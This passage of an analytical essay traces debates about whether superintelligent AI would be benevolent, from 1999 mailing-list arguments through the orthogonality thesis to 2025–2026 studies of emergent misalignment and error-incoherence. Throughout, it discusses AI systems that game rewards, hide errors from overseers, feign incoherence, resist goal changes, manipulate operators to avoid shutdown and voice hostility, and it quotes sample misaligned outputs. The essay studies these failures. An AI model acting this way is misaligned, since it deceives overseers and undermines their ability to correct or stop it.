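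On 1 March Brown described the machine Yudkowsky had in mind as a pure reasoning engine with no desires or preferences, only data and chains of argument. Such a machine would treat any morals people gave it as a temporary working hypothesis. Data and logic can establish that pressing a button will flood a city, but something else has to determine whether the machine presses it. If the machine always acts on its best argument, it has a rule for turning conclusions into actions, and that rule functions as a goal. Its designers would also have to decide what counts as an argument for doing something.

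Yudkowsky argued more successfully when he used people as examples. On 28 February he pointed out that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion, and that his own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". In another passage, which Brown quoted, he recalled that his entire moral system had twice collapsed and been rebuilt in about five seconds, each time because of a single sentence he had read.

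Bostrom replied on 1 March that fundamental values do change, as they may at puberty, but that people don't rationally choose the change. He also thought that professed values were often more like official policies than real motives, since otherwise everybody would be willing to suffer torment and death for them. He considered "do what is right" almost empty, but Yudkowsky answered the next day that it made a practical difference to him, because he would stop working towards the Singularity if he thought it was wrong.

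On 3 March, Bostrom described an imaginary robot called RatioBot to explain what he meant by a fundamental value. The robot moves around a small two-dimensional world and has two parts. One is a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number for its value. These numbers are the robot's fundamental values, or final goals. The other part simulates every sequence of actions ten moves ahead and picks the one that leads to the state with the highest number. A cleverer model, RatioBotII, has a third part that looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals.

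Yudkowsky replied later that day that the human mind doesn't work that way. He thought human purposes are propositions that can be true or false. He said that when he thinks his purpose ought to be different, it changes. He was describing people and said an AI need not work the same way, but he still predicted that any goals people programmed into an AI would be wrong and that the AI would eventually replace those goals. On 4 March Bostrom agreed that people are not like RatioBot, but said he didn't understand what it would mean for his values to be true. He called the stability of an AI's values an open question.

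An engineer could improve RatioBot's foresight from ten moves to a million without changing a number on its list of values, so skill at planning does not by itself correct a bad aim. But the example doesn't show that a real AI would keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking. If an AI resembled people in the way Yudkowsky described, learning and argument could change what it wanted, though not necessarily for the better.

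Brown's milder version of the optimistic view did not depend on moral truths. On 26 February he argued that AIs would revise their values as thoughtful people do, by noticing conflicts and applying old principles to new situations. The AIs would end up with views that people might share if people had the same intelligence and experience, and Brown asked whether anyone had a right to expect more. Bostrom replied two days later that people did have a right to expect more, at least if competition had produced selfish AIs that wiped out humanity and took its resources. Brown's argument works only for an AI that starts with something like human values and revises them roughly as people do. A bottle-making AI that removed every inconsistency from its goal, for example, would only become better at making bottles.

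On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky gave his boldest statement of convergence. He told Lee Daniel Crocker, another member, that neither of them would dream of doing anything irrevocable unless they had enough superintelligence to have reached the same truth, whatever ideas they started with. But he acknowledged that the most advanced minds might stay sensitive to their starting conditions. He was more worried that an early superhuman mind would run amok before it became that advanced.

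### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In a post to the SL4 list on 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky called his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake and explained how he had made it. His parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, kindness or emotional maturity. He thought this was false about humans, and still did in 2004. But defending the link between intelligence and goodness in people had primed him to assume the same link in AIs.

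This explains the mistake well. Clever people who become kinder as they learn more usually had some sympathy for others to begin with. Their intelligence helps them see whom they are hurting and how to stop. An AI without sympathy could learn the same facts and have no reason to act on them.

He described the change at greater length in a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had once believed that if humanity survived until the Singularity, the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 design, already treated an AI's benevolence as something people had to design, but he wrote that he had still not emotionally believed the effort could fail. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He credited this realisation to an "insight into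 optimization", and concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write the code.

Yudkowsky did not name the premise he had given up in either account, but both suggest it was the one about motivation. In the 2004 post he wrote that AI was likely to turn the solar system into paperclips, and that making it do something for people would take more work. Such an AI would have plenty of intelligence but no interest in what is right. The essay also refers to how small the target is among all possible designs. If only a small share of possible aims are good for people, a powerful machine whose aim is chosen carelessly will probably have a bad one, and its intelligence will help it achieve that aim. He could still believe that some answers to moral questions are better than others, and his later essay on the Outcome Pump still refers to what a person ought to wish for.

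His view of risk changed as well. In 1998 he thought the only way to learn whether superintelligences would be moral was to build one. Ten years later he wrote that a person who doesn't know the rules should refuse to go ahead until he knows it is safe. One reader of the essay asked how much his past failures had reduced his confidence in his current thinking. The question was fair, since he had been very sure of both views, and the only evidence he offered for the second was his reasons for it, not the fact that he had changed his mind.

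### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom kept the position he had taken in 1998. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he generalized this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

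Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also pointed out that the thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that people could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. He thought simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values.

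David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act supports the thesis. A man may believe that smoking will shorten his life, but he has no reason to quit unless he wants to live longer or cares about something else that an early death would spoil. If Hume was right, an AI could believe every moral truth and still have no motivation to act on any of them, so the premise about motivation would be false.

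Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true without it. He suggested that even if some moral beliefs motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or engineers might be able to build a mind so alien that it has nothing quite like beliefs and desires, and still direct it at any goal.

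He also defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He applied this definition to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom replied that it need not make the man any worse at planning, and that planning is the ability that makes an AI powerful.

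This reply makes the thesis easier to defend but narrows what it rules out. If intelligence just means skill at achieving goals, it is hardly surprising that it can serve bad ones. Bostrom also needs the claim that this skill alone would be enough to make a machine dangerous, which RatioBot makes plausible. The thesis therefore defeats the argument that a superintelligence must become good, but leaves open whether the AIs people build will tend to be good, since that depends on how they build them.

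Human examples are limited evidence about whether intelligence would give an AI good values. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists eminent scientists whose characters ranged from the amoral (Wernher von Braun) to the vindictive (Isaac Newton), along with a few, such as Ted Kaczynski, who did real evil. The list shows that great intelligence does not guarantee goodness, but because it was hand-picked, it cannot show that the two are unrelated in people. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought they were related. Whatever the relationship is in people, it may not hold for an AI, which may lack the human brain and upbringing that all these scientists had.

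### The Kantian alternative

The philosopher David Chalmers contrasted Hume's view with Immanuel Kant's in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Kant thought that a fully rational agent would also be moral. If that is true, and if machines become more rational as they become more intelligent, an intelligence explosion would also make them more moral. An AI that started with a bad aim would then correct it as it became superintelligent.

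Petersen (2016) wrote in *Superintelligence as superethical* that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave perhaps the best modern defence of Kant's position. On this view, an agent that seeks a consistent policy for acting is already reasoning ethically. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who wants to maximise suffering could be thoroughly consistent. To answer this objection, a Kantian has to find a contradiction in Caligula's reasoning that he would be forced to recognise, and philosophers still disagree about whether there is one.

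Parfit's Tuesday example gives the Kantian view slightly more support than Bostrom allowed. Petersen used a version by the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her strange preference does make her a bad planner, but this is because it changes with the day of the week, so the same problem doesn't arise for someone who wants paperclips every day.

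### Petersen's argument from complex goals

Petersen had a more original reason to think a superintelligence might become ethical. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is badly underspecified. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they would snap when used. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

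It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If an AI changes its goal because the old one failed to meet some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal already. If there was no standard, the change was arbitrary and the AI learned nothing. Petersen proposed that an AI could learn a final goal through coherence, which means fitting its beliefs, plans and goals together and being willing to revise any of them. He thought coherence was substantial enough to guide the AI's reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

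Petersen then argued that coherence would lead the AI to care about others. Software can copy and alter itself, so there would be no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant. The AI would expect its successors to pursue its purposes, and would see that its human designers had made it to pursue theirs. It would therefore consult their purposes when interpreting its own goal. An AI with the goal of making paperclips, for example, would make useful ones, because people want them to hold paper. Even if its designer were a mad scientist seeking revenge on her first boss, her goals would have grown out of other people's, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals. Petersen thought this was very close to ethical reasoning.

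The least convincing step in Petersen's argument is the one from the AI to its designers. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. Understanding where a goal came from doesn't commit anyone to the purpose behind it. Petersen could answer that an AI still learning its goal is in a different position, since it has to get the missing details from somewhere. But then the argument depends on what the AI treats as evidence about its goal, and Petersen acknowledged that nobody knew how to specify this in the learning scheme Bostrom discussed.

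The argument also assumes that if an AI learns its goal, it does so by reasoning about it. But training can give a neural network goals it has never reasoned about, so it may already have goals by the time it can think about them.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. If the six steps in his summary of the argument were independent, each would have to be about 82% likely for the conclusion to reach 30%. A reader could therefore find every step plausible and still expect the conclusion to be false. He also admitted that the argument might not cover simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip down to its alloy and dimensions, a superintelligence built to make as many of them as possible would have little left to learn about its goal, and people would be in serious trouble.

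### Knowing and caring

In 1999, nobody could test whether a machine that knew human values would also care about them, because no machine knew much about them.

The capable language models released since 2025 know a great deal about human morality. They can explain why most people would object to an act, apply a moral principle to an unfamiliar case and describe how different traditions would judge it. Bostrom was right that a machine could work out what people mean by their moral words, and systems much more limited than the one he imagined can already do it. This also answers part of Yudkowsky's worry about rigid definitions, because nobody has to define "human" for a model that already understands the word as well as most people do.

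The evidence about caring is more mixed. Models usually help people and refuse many harmful requests, but developers train them to do so, so it is hard to attribute this behavior to their intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the break-in at Hugging Face suggest that knowing what people want is not enough to make a system do it.

This evidence counts against the premise about motivation for existing systems, though someone who believes in moral convergence can answer that these systems are not yet intelligent enough. That answer would be more convincing if misconduct fell as models became more capable, without developers doing anything else to reduce it. But developers change the training with almost every model, so misconduct could fall because the training improved or rise because it rewarded cheating.

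Brown's version of the optimistic view fits language models better than Yudkowsky's. These models start from human writing rather than an arbitrary aim, so if they ever revise their own values, they may do so in ways people recognise. But a model that can imitate a thoughtful person's moral reasoning may not act on that reasoning, and its developers can't yet reliably tell whether it does.

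## Whether a faulty AI would turn hostile or merely break down

If neither careful instructions nor intelligence can guarantee good behaviour, some AIs will go wrong, and the harm they do will depend on how they fail. The most familiar answer, that they revolt, comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". Its artificial workers rise up and kill every human being except one. Early in the play, the factory's managers mention that a robot occasionally throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. They attribute this to a defect and scrap the robot, but Helena, a visitor, thinks it shows the robot has a soul.

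Many later stories followed Helena's interpretation and portrayed malfunctioning machines as resentful. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky called this theme "outright silly".

### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky argued that people rebel because their ancestors lived in tribes where politics largely determined who got food and mates. Evolution therefore gave people emotions that make them notice exploitation, resent low status and want to replace the chief.

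He explained self-favouring beliefs in a similar way, arguing that evolution favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. In his example, four equally able people want to be chief. The first admits that he wants the perks, so nobody supports him. The second honestly promises to serve the tribe about as well as anyone else would, which attracts little support. The third wants the perks and lies about it, but people have evolved to detect lies. The fourth wins because he sincerely but wrongly believes that he would serve the tribe far better than his rivals.

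His conclusion about AI follows in a few steps.

1. Resentment and self-favouring belief depend on complex mental machinery.
2. Evolution built that machinery in people under particular social pressures.
3. An AI that people design has not been through those pressures.
4. Complex machinery that works does not appear in code by accident.
5. So a fault is no likelier to bend an AI's beliefs or values towards itself than towards an arbitrary tadpole or quark.

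The fourth step is convincing for a handwritten program, because a random change may disable something but will hardly ever add a working sense of grievance. Yudkowsky also considered AIs that people breed by a process like evolution. He thought they would acquire self-favouring beliefs only if they competed and cooperated, had political uses for lies, and showed outward signs of their beliefs that were hard to fake. If their goals could mutate, he thought the most likely result was an AI whose final goal was to solve whatever problem its breeders set.

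Yudkowsky conceded one exception. Faults that make an AI value part of itself may be relatively common, because a fault is more likely to affect something inside the AI than an unrelated object outside it. Suppose an AI keeps a number in memory that stands for how happy people are. After a fault, it might value the number instead of the happiness, and so set the number as high as possible. Yudkowsky called this the "wirehead" failure. He still thought that such a fault would have nothing to help it spread through the AI's thinking, whereas people have evolved machinery that helps self-regard spread through theirs.

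The exception has turned out to matter more than he suggested, because reward hacking is a similar failure and developers see it often.

The argument covers only accidents. Yudkowsky warned that somebody could build a selfish AI on purpose, by making its own value its only final goal. He said it would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, without the other instincts that limit human selfishness. The revolt in Čapek's play also followed a deliberate change, since a scientist at the factory had altered some of the robots, at Helena's urging, to make them more like people.

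### Innocent mistakes

Yudkowsky expected most failures to be what he called non-malicious mistakes, in which an AI has the right goals but fails to achieve them. An AI whose goal is to keep people safe would make such a mistake if it dropped a refrigerator from a third-floor window without checking the pavement below.

He gave several reasons to find such mistakes the least frightening. The AI would regret the result, trace the cause and correct it, so each mistake would make the next less likely. Mistakes would also become rarer as the AI became more intelligent. An AI that had the power to do damage before it had the judgement to avoid it could put off a dangerous action for weeks until somebody improved its software, whereas people have to take risks to keep up with other people who take them.

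He also predicted the order in which failures would appear. Programmers could expect a hundred innocent mistakes before one that was a failure of friendliness, several dozen crashes before a mistake that destroyed the AI's wish to be friendly, and several dozen obvious disasters of that sort before one that nobody noticed. So if they had never seen an innocent mistake destroy an AI's friendliness, they could be fairly confident that it had never happened. For example, if there are 36 obvious disasters for every hidden one, and they occur in random order, the chance that the hidden one comes first is 1 in 37.

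Yudkowsky himself described how this could fail in his "Nightmare Scenario". In it, programmers miss an innocent error that flattens the whole goal system of a young AI that can modify itself. The AI is not yet intelligent enough to find the error, but by the time the effects appear, it is intelligent enough to hide them. The 1-in-37 estimate depends on how often disasters escape notice, so an AI that hides its disasters would change the estimate. He used the scenario to work out precautions, such as better ways to detect errors and designs that no single error could ruin.

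Part of his reassurance depends on the fact that he imagined an AI that would rewrite itself after a mistake, which today's language models generally do not do. Their developers have to notice the problem and train it away, and if they misjudge the cause, the new training can make things worse.

### Two designs that lose their goals

Two years earlier, in the "Posthuman mind control" thread, Yudkowsky's *Comparative AI disasters* (1999) described how an innocent design error could lead to either a shutdown or an escape. Yudkowsky imagined that he and Bostrom had each built an AI to the same plan, with one difference. Bostrom's AI starts with a fixed goal of maximising joy and has no reasons for it, while Yudkowsky's starts with a provisional goal that it reaches by reasoning about what might be good.

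Both AIs also have precautions such as "Don't harm humans" and "Don't delete these precautions". Yudkowsky's AI treats them as rules of thumb that it has reasons to think are probably right. Bostrom's AI treats them as certainties or further fixed goals, or has special code to enforce them. At first the two AIs make almost the same choices.

Yudkowsky realised that a goal can be seen as a stored shortcut, which saves an AI from repeatedly working out why a certain kind of situation calls for a certain kind of action. Once an AI started to improve its own design, it would probably notice this and replace its goal system with something more flexible.

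If Yudkowsky's AI replaces its goal system without thinking the change through, it erases its chain of reasoning and shuts down. Otherwise, it first translates the reasoning into the new system and carries on much as before. Bostrom's AI has no reasoning to translate. In the worst case, it mistakes its joy goal for a by-product of the clumsy old system and leaves it out. Its other commands may keep it running, and it may assemble new goals from its general knowledge, which nobody prepared for that purpose. "Lord knows what BAI [Bostrom's AI] will do," Yudkowsky wrote. It will either keep an inferior goal system or break loose.

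Although neither AI resents anybody, one shuts down and the other escapes because only the second still has something driving it to act after its goal is gone.

Bostrom could have argued, as he had about other changes of goal, that an AI that wants to maximise joy would refuse a redesign that left joy out. The disaster Yudkowsky described therefore happens only if the AI misunderstands what it is deleting, perhaps because its programmers wrongly explained where the goal came from. Yudkowsky also admitted that if either designer had done his job even roughly right, the AI would have urgently asked for advice before changing its goal system.

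He thought his own design safer partly because its goals were spread throughout its knowledge and reasoning, so they could grow back if one copy was lost. A trained neural network also spreads whatever aims it has across a vast set of adjustable numbers, but experiments in 2025 showed that this has not made the aims hard to dislodge.

### Two meanings of "random"

People who say that a faulty AI would behave randomly can mean either that its actions would be random or that its goal would be. If a fault makes a chess program choose its moves at random, the failure is incoherent, and the program will lose to a beginner. The failure is goal-directed if the fault instead gives the program a random goal, such as getting its king to the far corner of the board, because it will plan towards that corner as skilfully as before.

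A fault in an AI is reassuring only if it makes the AI act at random. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps and the AI picks at random among ten options at each step. Its chance of completing the plan is 1 in 10²⁰. It could still do damage with a single unlucky action, especially if it ran a chemical plant, but it could not carry out a campaign against people who were trying to stop it. An AI that pursues a randomly chosen goal doesn't have this limitation, because it still chooses its actions to achieve that goal.

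The quark argument is about which goal a fault would produce, not how well the AI would pursue it. An AI that came to value an arbitrary quark could pursue that goal as ably as it had once worked for people, and it might harm people along the way without any hostility towards them. Yudkowsky knew this, since his Riemann hypothesis example comes from the same document, so the quark argument may seem more reassuring on its own than he intended.

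An AI can also combine the two kinds of randomness. It may skilfully pursue one goal today and another tomorrow. This possibility complicates the experiments researchers have since used to study how models fail.

### Flawed code and hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave a trained model something like an accidental fault. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and even argued for enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Under the quark argument, one would instead expect a model that writes bad code and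 perhaps has some other meaningless quirk.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, so the flaws alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user insecure code without a warning.

The hostility appeared only some of the time. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 4.7% for one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a repeat of that experiment with 400 answers, in which 6.6% of the coherent ones were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

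Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training it on bad code. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they took this result as a sign that the training was drawing on something already present in the model.

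Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They found features that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the hostility most strongly. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o hostile, and turning it down in the hostile models reduced their hostility. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the text that some of the reasoning models produced while working out their answers. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress the hostility in the model trained on insecure code.

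Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models and tried to find out where the features came from. They trained each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and a matching model on good advice. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time, and the matching models at most 0.42% of the time. In one model, turning up one feature raised the rate to 62%.

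When the researchers searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This suggests where the 2001 argument fails for language models. Yudkowsky was probably right that a fault would not create complex human machinery from nothing. But a model trained on writing by and about resentful and power-hungry people has already learned to imitate them, without repeating the evolution that produced them. A small amount of further training can bring out that imitation.

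He had also guaranteed that an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make self-justifying speeches, since only "Evil Hollywood AIs do that". When Vetter and colleagues turned up one feature in a model, it produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me." The model presumably learned this style from the sort of fiction he was mocking.

However, the link to the villain stories is incomplete. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably make models hostile, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same material did. So the form or phrasing of the training examples matters as well as their subject.

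The study also offers a rough check on Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would crash dozens of times before anything damaged its friendliness. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, misaligned answers outnumbered incoherent ones, which made up between 3.75% and 17.92% of the total. But the researchers deliberately chose harmful training examples, which is very different from a random error in the code, and a hostile answer to a question does far less damage than the catastrophes Yudkowsky had in mind.

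### How real the hostility is

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that many such studies claim more than their evidence supports. Researchers usually ask another language model to score the answers, and the misalignment rate they report depends heavily on the scoring method. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many of the studies also used only about 50 test questions, and some used fewer than ten.

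In their other experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet-themed answers, 4.52% were. Perhaps any strange training weakens a model's safety training, and flawed code is just one example.

Given these figures, a rate of about 5%, such as the Qwen coding model's, is weak evidence. The higher rates are harder to dismiss. Vetter and colleagues used the same Llama model and got rates of 23% to 27% from harmful advice, though the two groups scored answers differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. The loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also saw it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Even if any kind of odd training is enough to cause the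 effect, the models gave hostile answers, which under the quark argument should have been meaningless.

A different objection is that there may be no stable villain behind the answers. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 questions to each of a range of models, 20 times each. They chose short, clear questions on which a consistent agent should have a settled view, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model then sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the spread is

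H = −Σ *p* log *p*

When all 20 answers agree, H is 0. When they split evenly between two incompatible positions, H is 0.69, and raising *e* to that power gives 2, the effective number of positions.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question (a score of 0.06), while the model trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 (a score of 0.89). When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. When asked whether it had goals its developers had not intended, it once said that it always strove for maximum power, and another time that it wanted to make the world a better place, whatever it took. A different model, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, sometimes claimed to be the chancellor of Germany. But when a user asked "Who am I?", it was just as likely to answer that the user was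 Hitler.

These models look more like broken machines that say rebellious things than like Čapek's rebels. Some of the confusion may come from damage, since the insecure-code model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%. But most of the other fine-tuned models were incoherent without such a drop in score.

This is reassuring only about models trained on one narrow thing. When Graham and colleagues mixed harmless examples into some politically slanted training sets, the resulting models were as consistent as the original, though they ran only a few trials. Companies train their models on enormous mixtures of material. If something in such a mixture gave a model a bad aim, the rest might keep the model consistent enough to pursue it.

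### Measuring the hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure directly whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. For example, a programming task might have one test, with a run scoring 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. The error is the average squared distance between a run's score and 1. The squared bias is the squared distance between the average score and 1. The variance is the average squared distance between each score and the average score.

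| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". It describes the kind of error a model makes, not the amount. In the table, the best programmer has the highest error-incoherence, because its few failures are unusual for it.

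They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also tend to need longer reasoning, they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had substantially higher error-incoherence.

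Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, as Yudkowsky had predicted more intelligent systems would. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose as size increased, although that trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers inferred that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

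They concluded that advanced AIs on hard tasks may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a bad goal. If so, the 2001 expectation of innocent mistakes would be closer to the truth than the prediction of rebellion. One remedy is to average several attempts, which reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for exam questions but often not for actions, such as sending an e-mail, that can't be averaged.

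The researchers note that their conclusion depends on the scoring rewarding roughly what people want. It did so in their tasks, which had clear right answers. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will learn the wrong thing more reliably, and bias will come to account for most of its error. A model that always cheats in the same way, for instance, has high bias and low variance.

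### Objections to the hot mess study

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper's summary was selective about the effect of model size, because larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so in most of the experiments that varied size. He also rejected the lesson drawn from the small networks, arguing that a tiny network that misses the lowest point of a surface lacks the ability to find it rather than having some other aim.

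His main complaint was about how incoherence was measured. A model could have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would make its errors almost entirely incoherent, but he saw no reason this would stop it from pursuing goals against his interests. Conversely, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. He added in the comments that a scheming AI could look friendly but incoherent while people were measuring it.

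Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for the accompanying blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He thought high variance and low bias would be much better, since any bad goal a model pursued would probably differ between copies and over time. He also argued that a deceptive schemer fits the framework as a case of high bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people do not want. This is true once the schemer acts, but a measurement taken while it is still pretending would not detect it. In the same discussion, a reply on behalf of the authors conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had studied, which was whether a model's errors are consistent across samples.

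*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the result about length may reflect the questions more than the models. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more, no matter who was answering. Graham and colleagues reported a more basic problem after reanalysing the study's data, which was that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite of the trend the paper claimed.

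The paper's best-supported finding is the link between length and inconsistent errors, whatever its cause. The claim about size is much weaker, and neither finding establishes how dangerous a single failure could be. Variance between runs shows that a model doesn't reach the same wrong result every time, but not that it was aimless during any one run. An AI that competently pursued a different bad goal in each of 30 runs would have high variance, and if it had enough power, people might not survive the first run.

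## Why an AI with arbitrary goals might destroy people anyway

An AI that skilfully pursues a pointless goal has no grudge against anyone, and Billy Brown expected it to leave people alone. On 26 March 1999, he told the Extropians list that he had heard many frightening stories about the Singularity and that none came close to making sense. He thought a self-improving AI would move from nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, to something more exotic before people even noticed, and he couldn't see it "being concerned about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms".

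Bostrom answered the next day, "Why not?" He said that if the AI would be even slightly better off with those atoms, everyone could die, unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical.

Brown replied on 29 March that a superintelligence would invent its own ethics, and that atoms are mostly useful for "bulky, clumsy, primitive applications". He thought it might turn a few cubic metres of matter into a computer and move itself into it. But it would then think 10¹² times faster than a person, so waiting one day for a larger project would feel like 2.7 billion years. He expected it to leave before it had used much of the Earth, either for a reality of its own design or for somewhere with exotic physics, such as the surface of a neutron star.

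Dan Clemmensen, another member, objected that an AI in such a hurry would not spend time travelling. If it wanted a neutron star, it would convert the Sun into one. Brown answered on 31 March that his destinations were only suggestions, and that a runaway AI would come up with something much better.

Bostrom's argument requires only that the AI find some use for the atoms and have no reason to leave them where they are. It doesn't depend on what a superintelligence would like best, which is what Brown was guessing. Even if the AI moved to a neutron star, it could leave a copy of itself behind to collect the atoms.

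### Machines that keep themselves running

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good had already considered how a machine might stop people from interfering with it. He wanted an association to study the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he explained why it might not work to simply be ready to cut the machine's power, as some people had suggested. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

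The early steps look like ordinary good management, so the operators may never see a clear moment to object. In Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, the program uses a quicker method. It fakes its death, so nobody has any reason to look for an off switch.

Good explained how a machine could keep itself running, but not why it would. He said only that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

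### The paperclip example

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains the example that later writers used most. He shows that an artificial mind need not have human motives by describing a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He then imagines that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake and give a superintelligence this goal, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

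The AI would also resist any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom had made the same point about fundamental values in 1999, and he now explained it by comparing the AI to a friend. A man who tries to become somebody who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a true friend wants to go on caring about you. Bostrom found this reassuring for an AI that starts out friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser would try to keep its goal of making paperclips. He limited the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal. People may not have one, and he took this as a reason to build AIs that do. Today's trained networks have no such explicit goal, so the argument applies to them less directly.

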